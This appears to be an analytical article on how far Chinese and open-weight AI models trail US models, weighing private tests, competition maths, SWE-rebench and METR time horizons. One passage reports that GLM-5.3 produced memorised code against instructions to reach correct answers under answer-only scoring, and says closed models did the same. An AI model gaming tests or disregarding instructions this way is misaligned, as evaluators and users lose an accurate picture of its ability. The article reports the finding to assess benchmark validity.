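| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 2.8 | 5.6 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by much more on the private test than on the public one, even after allowing for the ceiling. But GPT-5.5 is much better at PortBench than its SWE-bench score would suggest. Against Mythos Preview, the private gap is twice the public one instead of three and a half times, and against Opus 4.8 the two gaps are equal. If GLM-5.2's public score were simply inflated, it should lose ground to every US model when the test is private, but it loses ground to only three of these four.

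These ratios are only illustrative. CAISI's July scores for both tests are shares of test cases passed, but odds make most sense for separate tasks that a model either solves or fails. A program that passes 78% of its test cases might need one small fix or a complete rewrite. PortBench scores are also noisy, with a standard error of 4.5 points for GLM-5.2. If some SWE-bench problems have faulty marking, the highest achievable score is below 100%, and the public gaps near the top are larger than the odds suggest.

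Z.ai says GLM-5.2's coding ability is roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both from spring 2026. But CAISI's report found that on PortBench, an uncontaminated test, GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Followers also don't seem to have improved much on PortBench over the spring. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, two points above GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 came out about two months later and did slightly better on SWE-bench.

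### Memory, tuning, size and difficulty

Contamination is the first explanation to consider. The repairs tested in SWE-bench Verified are in the public history of well-known projects, so a model trained on that history may have seen the answers. A model asked to write a new program that nobody has published could not have seen the answer in training.

In an independent test in October, the security company Irregular planted faults in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can look for what has changed, which is a different skill from spotting a fault in unfamiliar code. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3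 not to output memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way, which would have earned full marks under a scheme that checks only the answer.

The 80% slightly overstates the effect, since in some of those runs the memorised code only confirmed something the model had already found. More importantly, Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. Contamination can widen the gap between public and private scores for any model. It can explain why followers do relatively worse on private tests only if they benefit from it more than leaders do. Irregular's result doesn't show whether they do, because there are no comparable rates for the closed models.

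A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing its problems, by training on many similar ones. Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason for open-weight models' weaker results on private benchmarks, and scaling01 makes a similar point about the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests are well known and easy to train for. DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5. This gap suggests tuning, but DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to report could also explain it. A company that reports the benchmarks where its model does best will look better than it would on an outside evaluator's average, even if it hasn't tuned for any of them.

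CAISI's evaluation contains a better check, although CAISI did not present it as one. To compare costs, CAISI looked for a US model that was not significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. PortBench is not public, so CAISI did not use it to choose the model. If DeepSeek had inflated its public scores more than OpenAI had, GPT-5.4 mini should have scored higher than V4 Pro on PortBench.

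| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public hacking challenges) | 32% | 32% |
| FrontierScience (public) | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public mathematics) | 90% | 97% |

The exact tie between DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's small model on the hacking challenges may be luck, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them. The one large difference is in public competition mathematics, where DeepSeek's model is ahead, and that could be a sign of tuning or just of being good at mathematics. A single pair of models cannot settle the matter, and OpenAI may well tune its small models to public benchmarks too. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that the drop from public to private programming tests is limited to Chinese or open-weight developers.

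Small size might explain the results for GPT-5.4 mini, since small models often do well on short questions but struggle with more demanding tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro is less obviously a small model. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, and infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have about 1.5 trillion. By that estimate, DeepSeek's model is about as large as they are. It may still be smaller in ways that matter, such as the number of parameters it uses for each token or the amount of computation used to train it, but US developers don't publish these figures.

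Difficulty is probably a better explanation than secrecy. Rewriting a whole program takes longer than fixing one fault, and in May CAISI gave models twice the token budget for PortBench that it gave them for SWE-bench. CAISI's hacking challenges got the same larger budget. The followers do badly on these challenges even though they are public. GPT-5.5's odds of solving them were 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, so public tests can also show a wide gap.

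The pattern goes back further. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model at the time, which were close to GPT-5's on most academic questions and well behind on hacking:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge across subjects) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 93.1% |
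| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored well above Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, but it was only slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one and clearly behind it on the other. On the software and hacking tasks in the table, it scored below even Opus 4, which was more than five months older. GPT-5's odds of success were over four times those of Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench and about 1.3 times on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench ratio was close to that between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on the same test half a year later.

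None of this rules out tuning, because the hard public tests may be the ones that followers have not yet trained for. Distinguishing tuning from a real gap in ability would require problems of a familiar kind and difficulty that no model could have seen. Newly set competition problems roughly meet that requirement.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

In October 2026, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, used the LiveBench scores given earlier to put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 3%. According to Mint, the gap had been 15% early in the year and 9% in May. About a month and a half after Lea's estimate, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 28% by the same calculation. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

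The ceiling on scores explains little of the small gap on LiveBench, where Anthropic's model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. If Anthropic's model had had twice DeepSeek's odds of success, DeepSeek would have scored about 71.5, a gap of 14%. V4.1 Flash was therefore close to the leader on these particular tests. The odds ratio was about 1.2 on LiveBench and 2.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, if we make the crude assumption that index points are success rates.

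The two figures also compare different models at different times. Lea's analysis came before Fable 5.2 and used DeepSeek's model as the follower, not Moonshot's. Artificial Analysis's tests changed too, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the additions, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up. We therefore can't tell how much the real gap grew between October and late November. Tom's Hardware's own figure of up to nine months is a projection of how far chip controls and defences against distillation might widen the gap, which Mozilla estimated in September at three to six months. Only three of the 15 models that LiveBench ranked were Chinese, so a near-tie at the top is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

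Kimi K3 allows a cleaner comparison, because scaling01 measured its lag on two indexes in the same week. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index. Kimi K3 is very good at tests of agents and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. The Epoch score drew on chess puzzles and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Kimi K3's early results were behind those of GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 prefers the Epoch index as a measure of general ability and regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. A customer choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about everyday usefulness.

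Moonshot's launch figures for Kimi K3 show the effect of benchmark selection most plainly. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published results for, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the benchmarks test vision, twelve test agents, eight test coding and three test reasoning and knowledge. None test cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and very little of the set is serious mathematics. Counting wins also gives a half-point lead the same weight as a twenty-point lead. scaling01 thinks the results show that Kimi K3 is comparable to current US models at coding, but cannot show that it is better overall than any of them.

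Followers leave out different capabilities. Moonshot's model handles images well, while Z.ai's flagship models don't handle them at all. *GLM-5.3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that this helps Z.ai get competitive scores, because the last stages of training are easier for a company that serves fewer purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic have very large businesses whose customers use their models in many ways, so they can't drop the inconvenient uses. Lambert admits that he is overstating the case a little, since Z.ai has a sizeable business of its own. If he is right, Z.ai keeps up partly by staying narrow, and matching the full range of abilities would cost it more than you would guess from its coding scores. A text-only model could not attempt Epoch's furniture test, on which open-weight models that accept images trailed by about seven months, during a period when the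 best score rose from 28% to 80%.

Followers do well on some outside tests. FrontierSWE is an independent benchmark of difficult software projects. In September, according to the business site KrASIA, GLM-5.3 ranked second on it, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GLM-5.3's average rank was 4.5 and Fable 5's was 2.9. Kimi K3 led every model, including Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, where models compete to make appealing web pages. The FrontierSWE result weakens the case for reading PortBench as proof that followers can't do substantial programming. However, GLM-5.3 is newer than the model CAISI tested, and it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which may have suited it better than CAISI's generic agent. A ranking also can't show how many months behind a model is. Still, in software, at least, there is now serious evidence against a wide private gap as well as evidence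 for one.

The best evidence on unusual problems is older and comes from WeirdML, a set of 19 odd machine-learning tasks that require careful thought about the data. In each run, a model gets five attempts at a program, and its best attempt counts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML to test models going back to GPT-4. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, they still had not matched o1. The revised DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025 fell short of o1 on these tasks, even though it had closed the gap on SemiAnalysis's composite of standard reasoning benchmarks after eight and a half months. By the post's own account, this rests on very little data. The post also dates from the summer of 2025, and several generations of open-weight models have come out since, so it doesn't show where followers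 stand now.

### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

Much of the case for a gap in private programming tests depends on evaluations by CAISI, and there is reason to be wary of them because CAISI has an evident interest in finding that US models are better. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on exporting AI chips to China. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 under a headline that included the words "shortcomings and risks". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", as GovCon Exec reported.

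PortBench makes this worse because outsiders cannot inspect it. They can't check whether its programs or languages happen to suit some models, or whether the marking is sound. In May CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description, but its July report contains only a short entry. The test's value depends on its secrecy, so the problem cannot be fully solved, although CAISI could let an independent auditor inspect the test.

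CAISI's main defence is its procedure. It fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop tests that a Chinese model did well on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend. It checked this set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its US rival on most tests, and it scored GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.8 on two of its three mathematics tests, by two points on one and one and a half on the other.

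These answers are good but incomplete. One chart in the May evaluation compares the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose with benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lags. CAISI fixed the suite in advance, but it picked the tests in that chart by their results. The eight-month estimate is more reliable because it draws on all 16 benchmarks. Reproducing a score on short science questions also shows only that the model was running properly, not that CAISI's agent software, which was the same for every model, brought out the best in each. CAISI says that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different prompts, software and token budgets. Using the same software for every model would exaggerate the gap if followers' models depend more than leaders' on software that suits them, and the FrontierSWE ranking gives some reason to suspect that they do.

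AISI's tests offer a partial check on CAISI's, though AISI belongs to an allied government and shares work with CAISI. Like CAISI, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. On longer exercises, AISI found that it performed about as well as the older Opus 4.5. AISI also thinks the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for earlier open-weight models. A joint preliminary assessment by CAISI and AISI placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 in cyber ability.

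CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.3, in a report published on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), CAISI's report rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It covered only cyber skills, so it does not update the PortBench comparison.

Epoch AI, which is not a government body, finds a lag of six months under its stricter rule, the same as CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2. The estimate of an overall lag of about half a year therefore doesn't depend much on trusting CAISI. But the claim that followers fall further behind on programming tests they have never seen still depends heavily on a test that only CAISI can check.

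## Newly set competition problems as a test of real lag

Competition problems are a public alternative to private tests like PortBench. Mathematics contest organisers write new problems every year, keep them secret until the exam and publish them soon afterwards. A model finished before the exam can't have memorised the answers, and anyone can test it on the problems.

A fair comparison between a leader and a follower requires new problems and models that were both released before the contest. The models should get similar amounts of computing power, since a model that reasons for longer usually scores higher. The evaluator should give each model the same stated number of attempts, because the best of five attempts usually beats the average of five. The grader should have no stake in the result. Hardly any published comparison meets all of these conditions.

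Release dates are more reliable for open-weight followers than for closed leaders. Downloaded weights don't change, whereas a company can update a closed model without renaming it. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's official release date doesn't prove that the version tested had never seen the problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) considers the risk minimal if testing happens within a few days of the contest, because companies need much longer than that to train on new data.

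### Last year's paper and this year's

Balunovic and colleagues tested more than 50 models on seven sets of 2025 competition problems in *MathArena*. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American school contest. Because some years' exams are harder than others, they used students' results to predict how each model should score on the 2024 exam. For example, a model that matched the top tenth of students in 2025 should also match the top tenth in 2024. Many models beat this prediction by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba, beat it by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

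Memorization therefore inflated some scores far more than others, and not only those of followers. A contest's fame may also affect how much scores are inflated. The table compares same-year results on AIME and CMIMC, a lesser-known contest at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Model | AIME 2025 | CMIMC 2025 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 90.0% | 85.6% | 4.4 |
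| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7% | 75.6% | 16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 17.3 |
| GLM 4.5 | 93.3% | 71.3% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 58.1% | 29.4 |

GLM 4.5 was less than two points behind GPT-5 on AIME but almost nineteen behind on CMIMC. Google's model dropped even further between the two contests, so GLM 4.5's drop isn't good evidence that followers in particular have inflated AIME scores. The two models whose scores fell least are both from OpenAI, and one of them is open-weight. Most of these models came out months after both contests, so the table can't separate the effect of memorization from that of CMIMC's greater difficulty.

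By 2026 AIME was no longer useful for measuring the lag. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team's later paper, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on that year's exam. LLM Stats' *AIME 2026* lists 96.4% for Kimi K2.6 and 95.3% for GLM-5.1. The exam has 30 problems, so the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is about half a problem.

### What 30 problems can show

Suppose one model solves 27 of 30 new problems and another solves 24, for scores of 90% and 80%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a score p on n problems, which the MathArena team also uses, is

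p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a range of 79% to 100% for the stronger model (the formula gives an upper limit of 101%) and 66% to 94% for the weaker one. The ranges overlap heavily, but ranges can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to calculate the interval for the difference itself. The difference is 10 points plus or minus 18, which means the "weaker" model could be anywhere from 8 points better to 28 points worse.

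Comparing the models problem by problem can be more precise because both took the same exam, but a three-problem gap is still too small to show that one is better. In the clearest case, the higher-scoring model solves every problem the other does, plus three more. If the two models were equally capable, each of those three problems would be equally likely to be solved by either model, and the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

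The uncertainty is just as large in months. MathArena's best average score rose 39 points, from 45% to 84%, in the year to May 2026. If contest scores rose at that rate, a 10-point gap would be a lag of about three months, but the interval would run from about two months ahead to nearly nine months behind. A single contest is therefore too small to distinguish a three-month lag from a six-month one. With about 100 problems, the interval around an observed 10-point gap would just exclude zero. To detect a gap of that size four times in five, an evaluator would need about 200.

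MathArena lets each model answer every problem four times and counts 120 answers for a 30-problem competition, which narrows the interval for the difference to 10 points plus or minus 9. This is a fair measure of how well the models do on those 30 problems, but a much weaker guide to how they would do on 30 others, because four answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

### Contests that require proofs

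Proof contests are still hard enough to separate models, and the best OpenAI models are far ahead on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes the American national math olympiad (USAMO) and two tests that the team built from newly published research papers. In ArXivMath, models answer research questions. In BrokenArXiv, they are asked to prove statements that the team has altered to be false, and they pass if they spot the error or admit that they have no proof.

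| Model (2026 release) | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 82.3% | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 76.1% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | 72.5% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |

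USAMO took place in March, before DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 came out, so either model could have gained an unfair advantage over GPT-5.4 by seeing the solutions. Both still scored at least 34 points lower, a gap the timing can't explain. The MathArena team concludes that open models trail by more on tests that need more than a final answer. This is true of the gap with OpenAI, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on USAMO than either Chinese model. USAMO has only six problems, and the team warns against using such small contests to rank models.

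USAMO proofs were graded unusually carefully. Three AI models marked them and people then reviewed every solution, which also showed how reliable the AI graders were. GPT-5.4 nearly always graded correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Opus 4.6 66% when it deserved 47%, but gave GPT-5.4 the correct 95%. A grader that is lenient mainly with flawed proofs makes the gap between strong and weak models look smaller, in this case 29 points instead of 48.

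Human graders also marked MathArena's run on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the hardest school contest, which has six problems worth seven points each. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best by comparing them in a knockout tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points out of 42, OpenAI's o3 averaged 7.0, and DeepSeek's revised R1 averaged 2.9. All three models were available before the contest, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons. Although each model had the same number of attempts, a full set of answers cost $108 from Gemini and $15 from DeepSeek.

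### The Olympiad from 2025 to 2026

Those scores were far below medal level, but companies announced gold-level results from other systems the same month. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points. Google DeepMind presented its gold as official. OpenAI evaluated its own experimental model and said it had followed the human rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*).

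It wasn't clear how much of the advantage lay in the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Google's result realised potential that public models already had. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang also claimed a gold that July, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), using a procedure for checking and improving proofs that isn't tied to any one model.

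DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's open-weight model for proofs, came out on 27 November 2025 and solved five of the six IMO problems, according to ShiZhen AI in *DeepSeekMath‑V2 Scores 118/120 on Putnam and Achieves Gold‑Level IMO Performance*. The release came a little over four months after the American announcements. But DeepSeek reported the result itself, and the problems and their solutions had been public since July.

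The delay also depends on whether systems are dated by announcement or by public release. DeepSeek was four months behind by announcement, but a comment on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* pointed out that Google was still restricting its gold-level system to selected testers at the time. The commenter thought DeepSeek's might be the first gold-level system of its kind that the public could use.

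The Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, provided stronger evidence in December. The Decoder's *Deepseekmath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* had reported DeepSeek's claim of 118 points out of 120 (98%) on an earlier Putnam paper. For the 2025 contest, the MathArena team arranged for the official jury to mark proofs by AI systems that were already available. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in the software set-up from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86%. This would have put it among the top three humans, and it confirmed that a follower's system could write proofs at that level on new problems. The score was lower than the one DeepSeek claimed on the older paper, though the model and the problems were both different.

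Two Chinese companies were the first to announce perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Huawei claimed one for its system Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) claimed one for dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and allowed no human help. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP story in The Standard, attributes both scores to the companies and cites the official scoreboard only for the human results, in which seven of 666 contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu's score may well be official, but the public evidence for that is its own statement, and Huawei's claim comes with less detail about grading.

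The best side-by-side comparison on these problems is *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) by Cline, which makes software for coding agents. It covers eight models, six of which are in the table. Problems 1, 4 and 5 were the only ones that most of the models solved.

| Model | Problems 1, 4 and 5 (out of 21) | Problems 2, 3 and 6 (out of 21) | Total | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
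| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 21 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21 | 20 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 14 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 9 | 30 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 | 9 | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |

The cut-off for gold was 29, so DeepSeek's small model and OpenAI's best one fall in the same medal class. All six models scored the same on three of the six problems, so any estimate of the lag from this contest would be based on the other three.

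Cline's method makes the totals even less certain. Cline ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but did not say how many attempts each model had. AI models graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lenient grader from USAMO, settled disagreements. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave Kimi K3 the same six problems and reported full marks, seven points more than Cline had given it. That difference is as large as the gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Cline's table.

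### Software tasks that change every month

Contests provide less evidence about programming. MathArena tested six models on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need code, but all six were closed US models. Scores varied widely even among these leading models, from 55% for GPT-5 to 12.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SWE-rebench comes closer to ordinary programming work because it tests models on fixing recent bugs from public software projects. Every model runs in the same simple agent with the same prompts, and the leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model (*SWE-rebench*, 2025). In the February 2026 round of 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3%, GPT-5.2 solved 64.4%, GLM-5 solved 62.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 60.9% (SWE-rebench, 2026).

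GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 offer the cleanest comparison because both were on the leaderboard in December, before the tasks existed. They scored 3.5 points apart, but DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 3.1 million tokens per task, roughly three times GPT-5.2's 1.0 million. In five attempts at each task, both models solved 42 tasks at least once. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 24 of them every time, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 solved 40 at least once and 34 every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 can often find the answer eventually, but its inconsistency is a disadvantage for a customer who runs each task once.

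Some followers' scores drop more than leaders' scores when the tasks are new. The older scores here come from Steel.dev's list of SWE-bench Verified results, most of which the developers reported themselves.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (old tasks) | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 64.4% | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 62.3% | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 60.7% | 18.9 |
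| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% | 25.6 |

MiniMax's model was level with GPT-5.2 on the old tasks and almost ten points behind on the new ones. It was also about eleven points behind in January, according to AI-Radar (2026), so bad luck is a less likely explanation. Developers probably used different agent software for the old tests, so these drops in score don't measure contamination alone. MiniMax is also only one follower, and GLM-5 matched GPT-5.4 at its medium setting on the February tasks.

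The gaps between models on the SWE-rebench leaderboard change a lot from month to month. Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 by 9.6 points in January and 2.5 in February. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Kimi K2.5 by six points in January and lost to it by one in February. SWE-rebench removed a limit on the number of steps and made other changes to its method between the two rounds, so not all of the change is chance. But with 57 tasks, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The printed error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

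Replacing the tasks at least keeps scores from bunching near the maximum. On the fixed problems of SWE-bench Verified, which Vals AI has archived, DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro solves about 96%, within one point of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### What contest results leave out

A new problem can still resemble an old one. Balunovic and colleagues searched online for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight from AIME and one from HMMT. These were mostly easy problems and didn't change the overall results. Competition problems also draw on familiar techniques, which a model can practise on thousands of past papers without seeing the new one.

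Contests also suit followers because a program can check numerical answers, which makes past problems good material for reinforcement learning. Proofs are harder to check automatically, but DeepSeekMath-V2 has one part that writes proofs and another that verifies them.

New tests can hit a ceiling too. On the 2026 International Physics Olympiad, Zhao and colleagues gave the same 29.75 points out of 30 to GPT-5.5, two Gemini models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max. All of them had come out by May, two months before the contest. On that year's chemistry olympiad, the two Gemini models scored 54 to 55 out of 60, while the three Chinese models scored 47 to 49. The tie in physics was a tie at the ceiling. (Gemini 3.5 Flash marked both contests, including its own answers, though its marks on earlier papers had stayed within a point of human medallists' totals.)

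Parity on new problems is good evidence that a follower's reasoning isn't just memory, at least on short problems with definite answers. Doing well in one contest also predicts doing well in others: Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC. Contest results are a much poorer guide to performance on longer or less tidy work. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 points on USAMO, but in CAISI's tests it was well behind Opus 4.6 at rewriting programs and hacking.

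## Long autonomous tasks

An agent that rewrites a program or sorts out a company's records has to get many steps right in a row, often with nobody checking until the end. Followers may find this harder to copy than contest mathematics, partly because a model trained on a teacher's transcripts becomes unreliable in situations they don't cover. But longer tasks also magnify any difference in reliability, whatever its cause, so results on long tests are easy to misread.

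### Why length magnifies small differences

If a task has N steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^N. Two models that succeed on 99% and 97% of steps therefore score almost the same on a one-step test but very differently on a long one.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
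| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 32 | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.01% |

The gap in points shrinks again on tasks that defeat both models, although the ratio between the two scores keeps growing.

A wide gap in scores can reflect a short lag. The better model has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and the weaker one has the same chance on a 23-step task, so the better model can handle tasks three times as long. If the task length that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, a common recent estimate, the weaker model is a little over six months behind. It is just as far behind on the ten-step task, where the scores are much closer. To show that performance on long tasks is especially hard to copy, an evaluator would have to find a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones.

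The simple model's weakest assumption is that a single mistake ruins the task. Real agents run tests, read error messages and backtrack. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r). An agent that errs on 3% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes will finish a 100-step task 74% of the time, while one that errs on only 1% of steps but repairs half its mistakes will finish 61% of the time. An agent that makes more mistakes can therefore finish more long tasks, but short questions reveal little of this advantage.

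Steps also differ in difficulty. A 100-step task may contain one step that a model can't do, and the model then fails the task even if it does the other 99 correctly.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a task's length by how long it takes people instead of by the number of steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes.

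METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. A two-hour horizon is a measure of difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

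METR's early evaluations of followers' models found lags of about four to six months. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed V3, released in December 2024, level with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 slightly above o1-preview and roughly at the September 2024 frontier, four months before R1's release. R1 was only marginally better than V3, so the reasoning training that brought it close to o1 on headline benchmarks barely improved its autonomy. In June 2025, METR tested more DeepSeek models and several Qwen models, and found that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were near the late-2024 frontier.

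In the newest estimate, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla calculated that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months.

There are good reasons to be careful with this estimate. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. Mozilla's rate for closed models is also slower than the four-month doubling that scaling01 and others use. At that faster rate, the gap would barely shrink. METR's log up to May 2026 lists no Chinese or open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, which it added in November 2025. Unless METR added some over the summer, Mozilla's figure for 2026 is an extrapolation from older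 models. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

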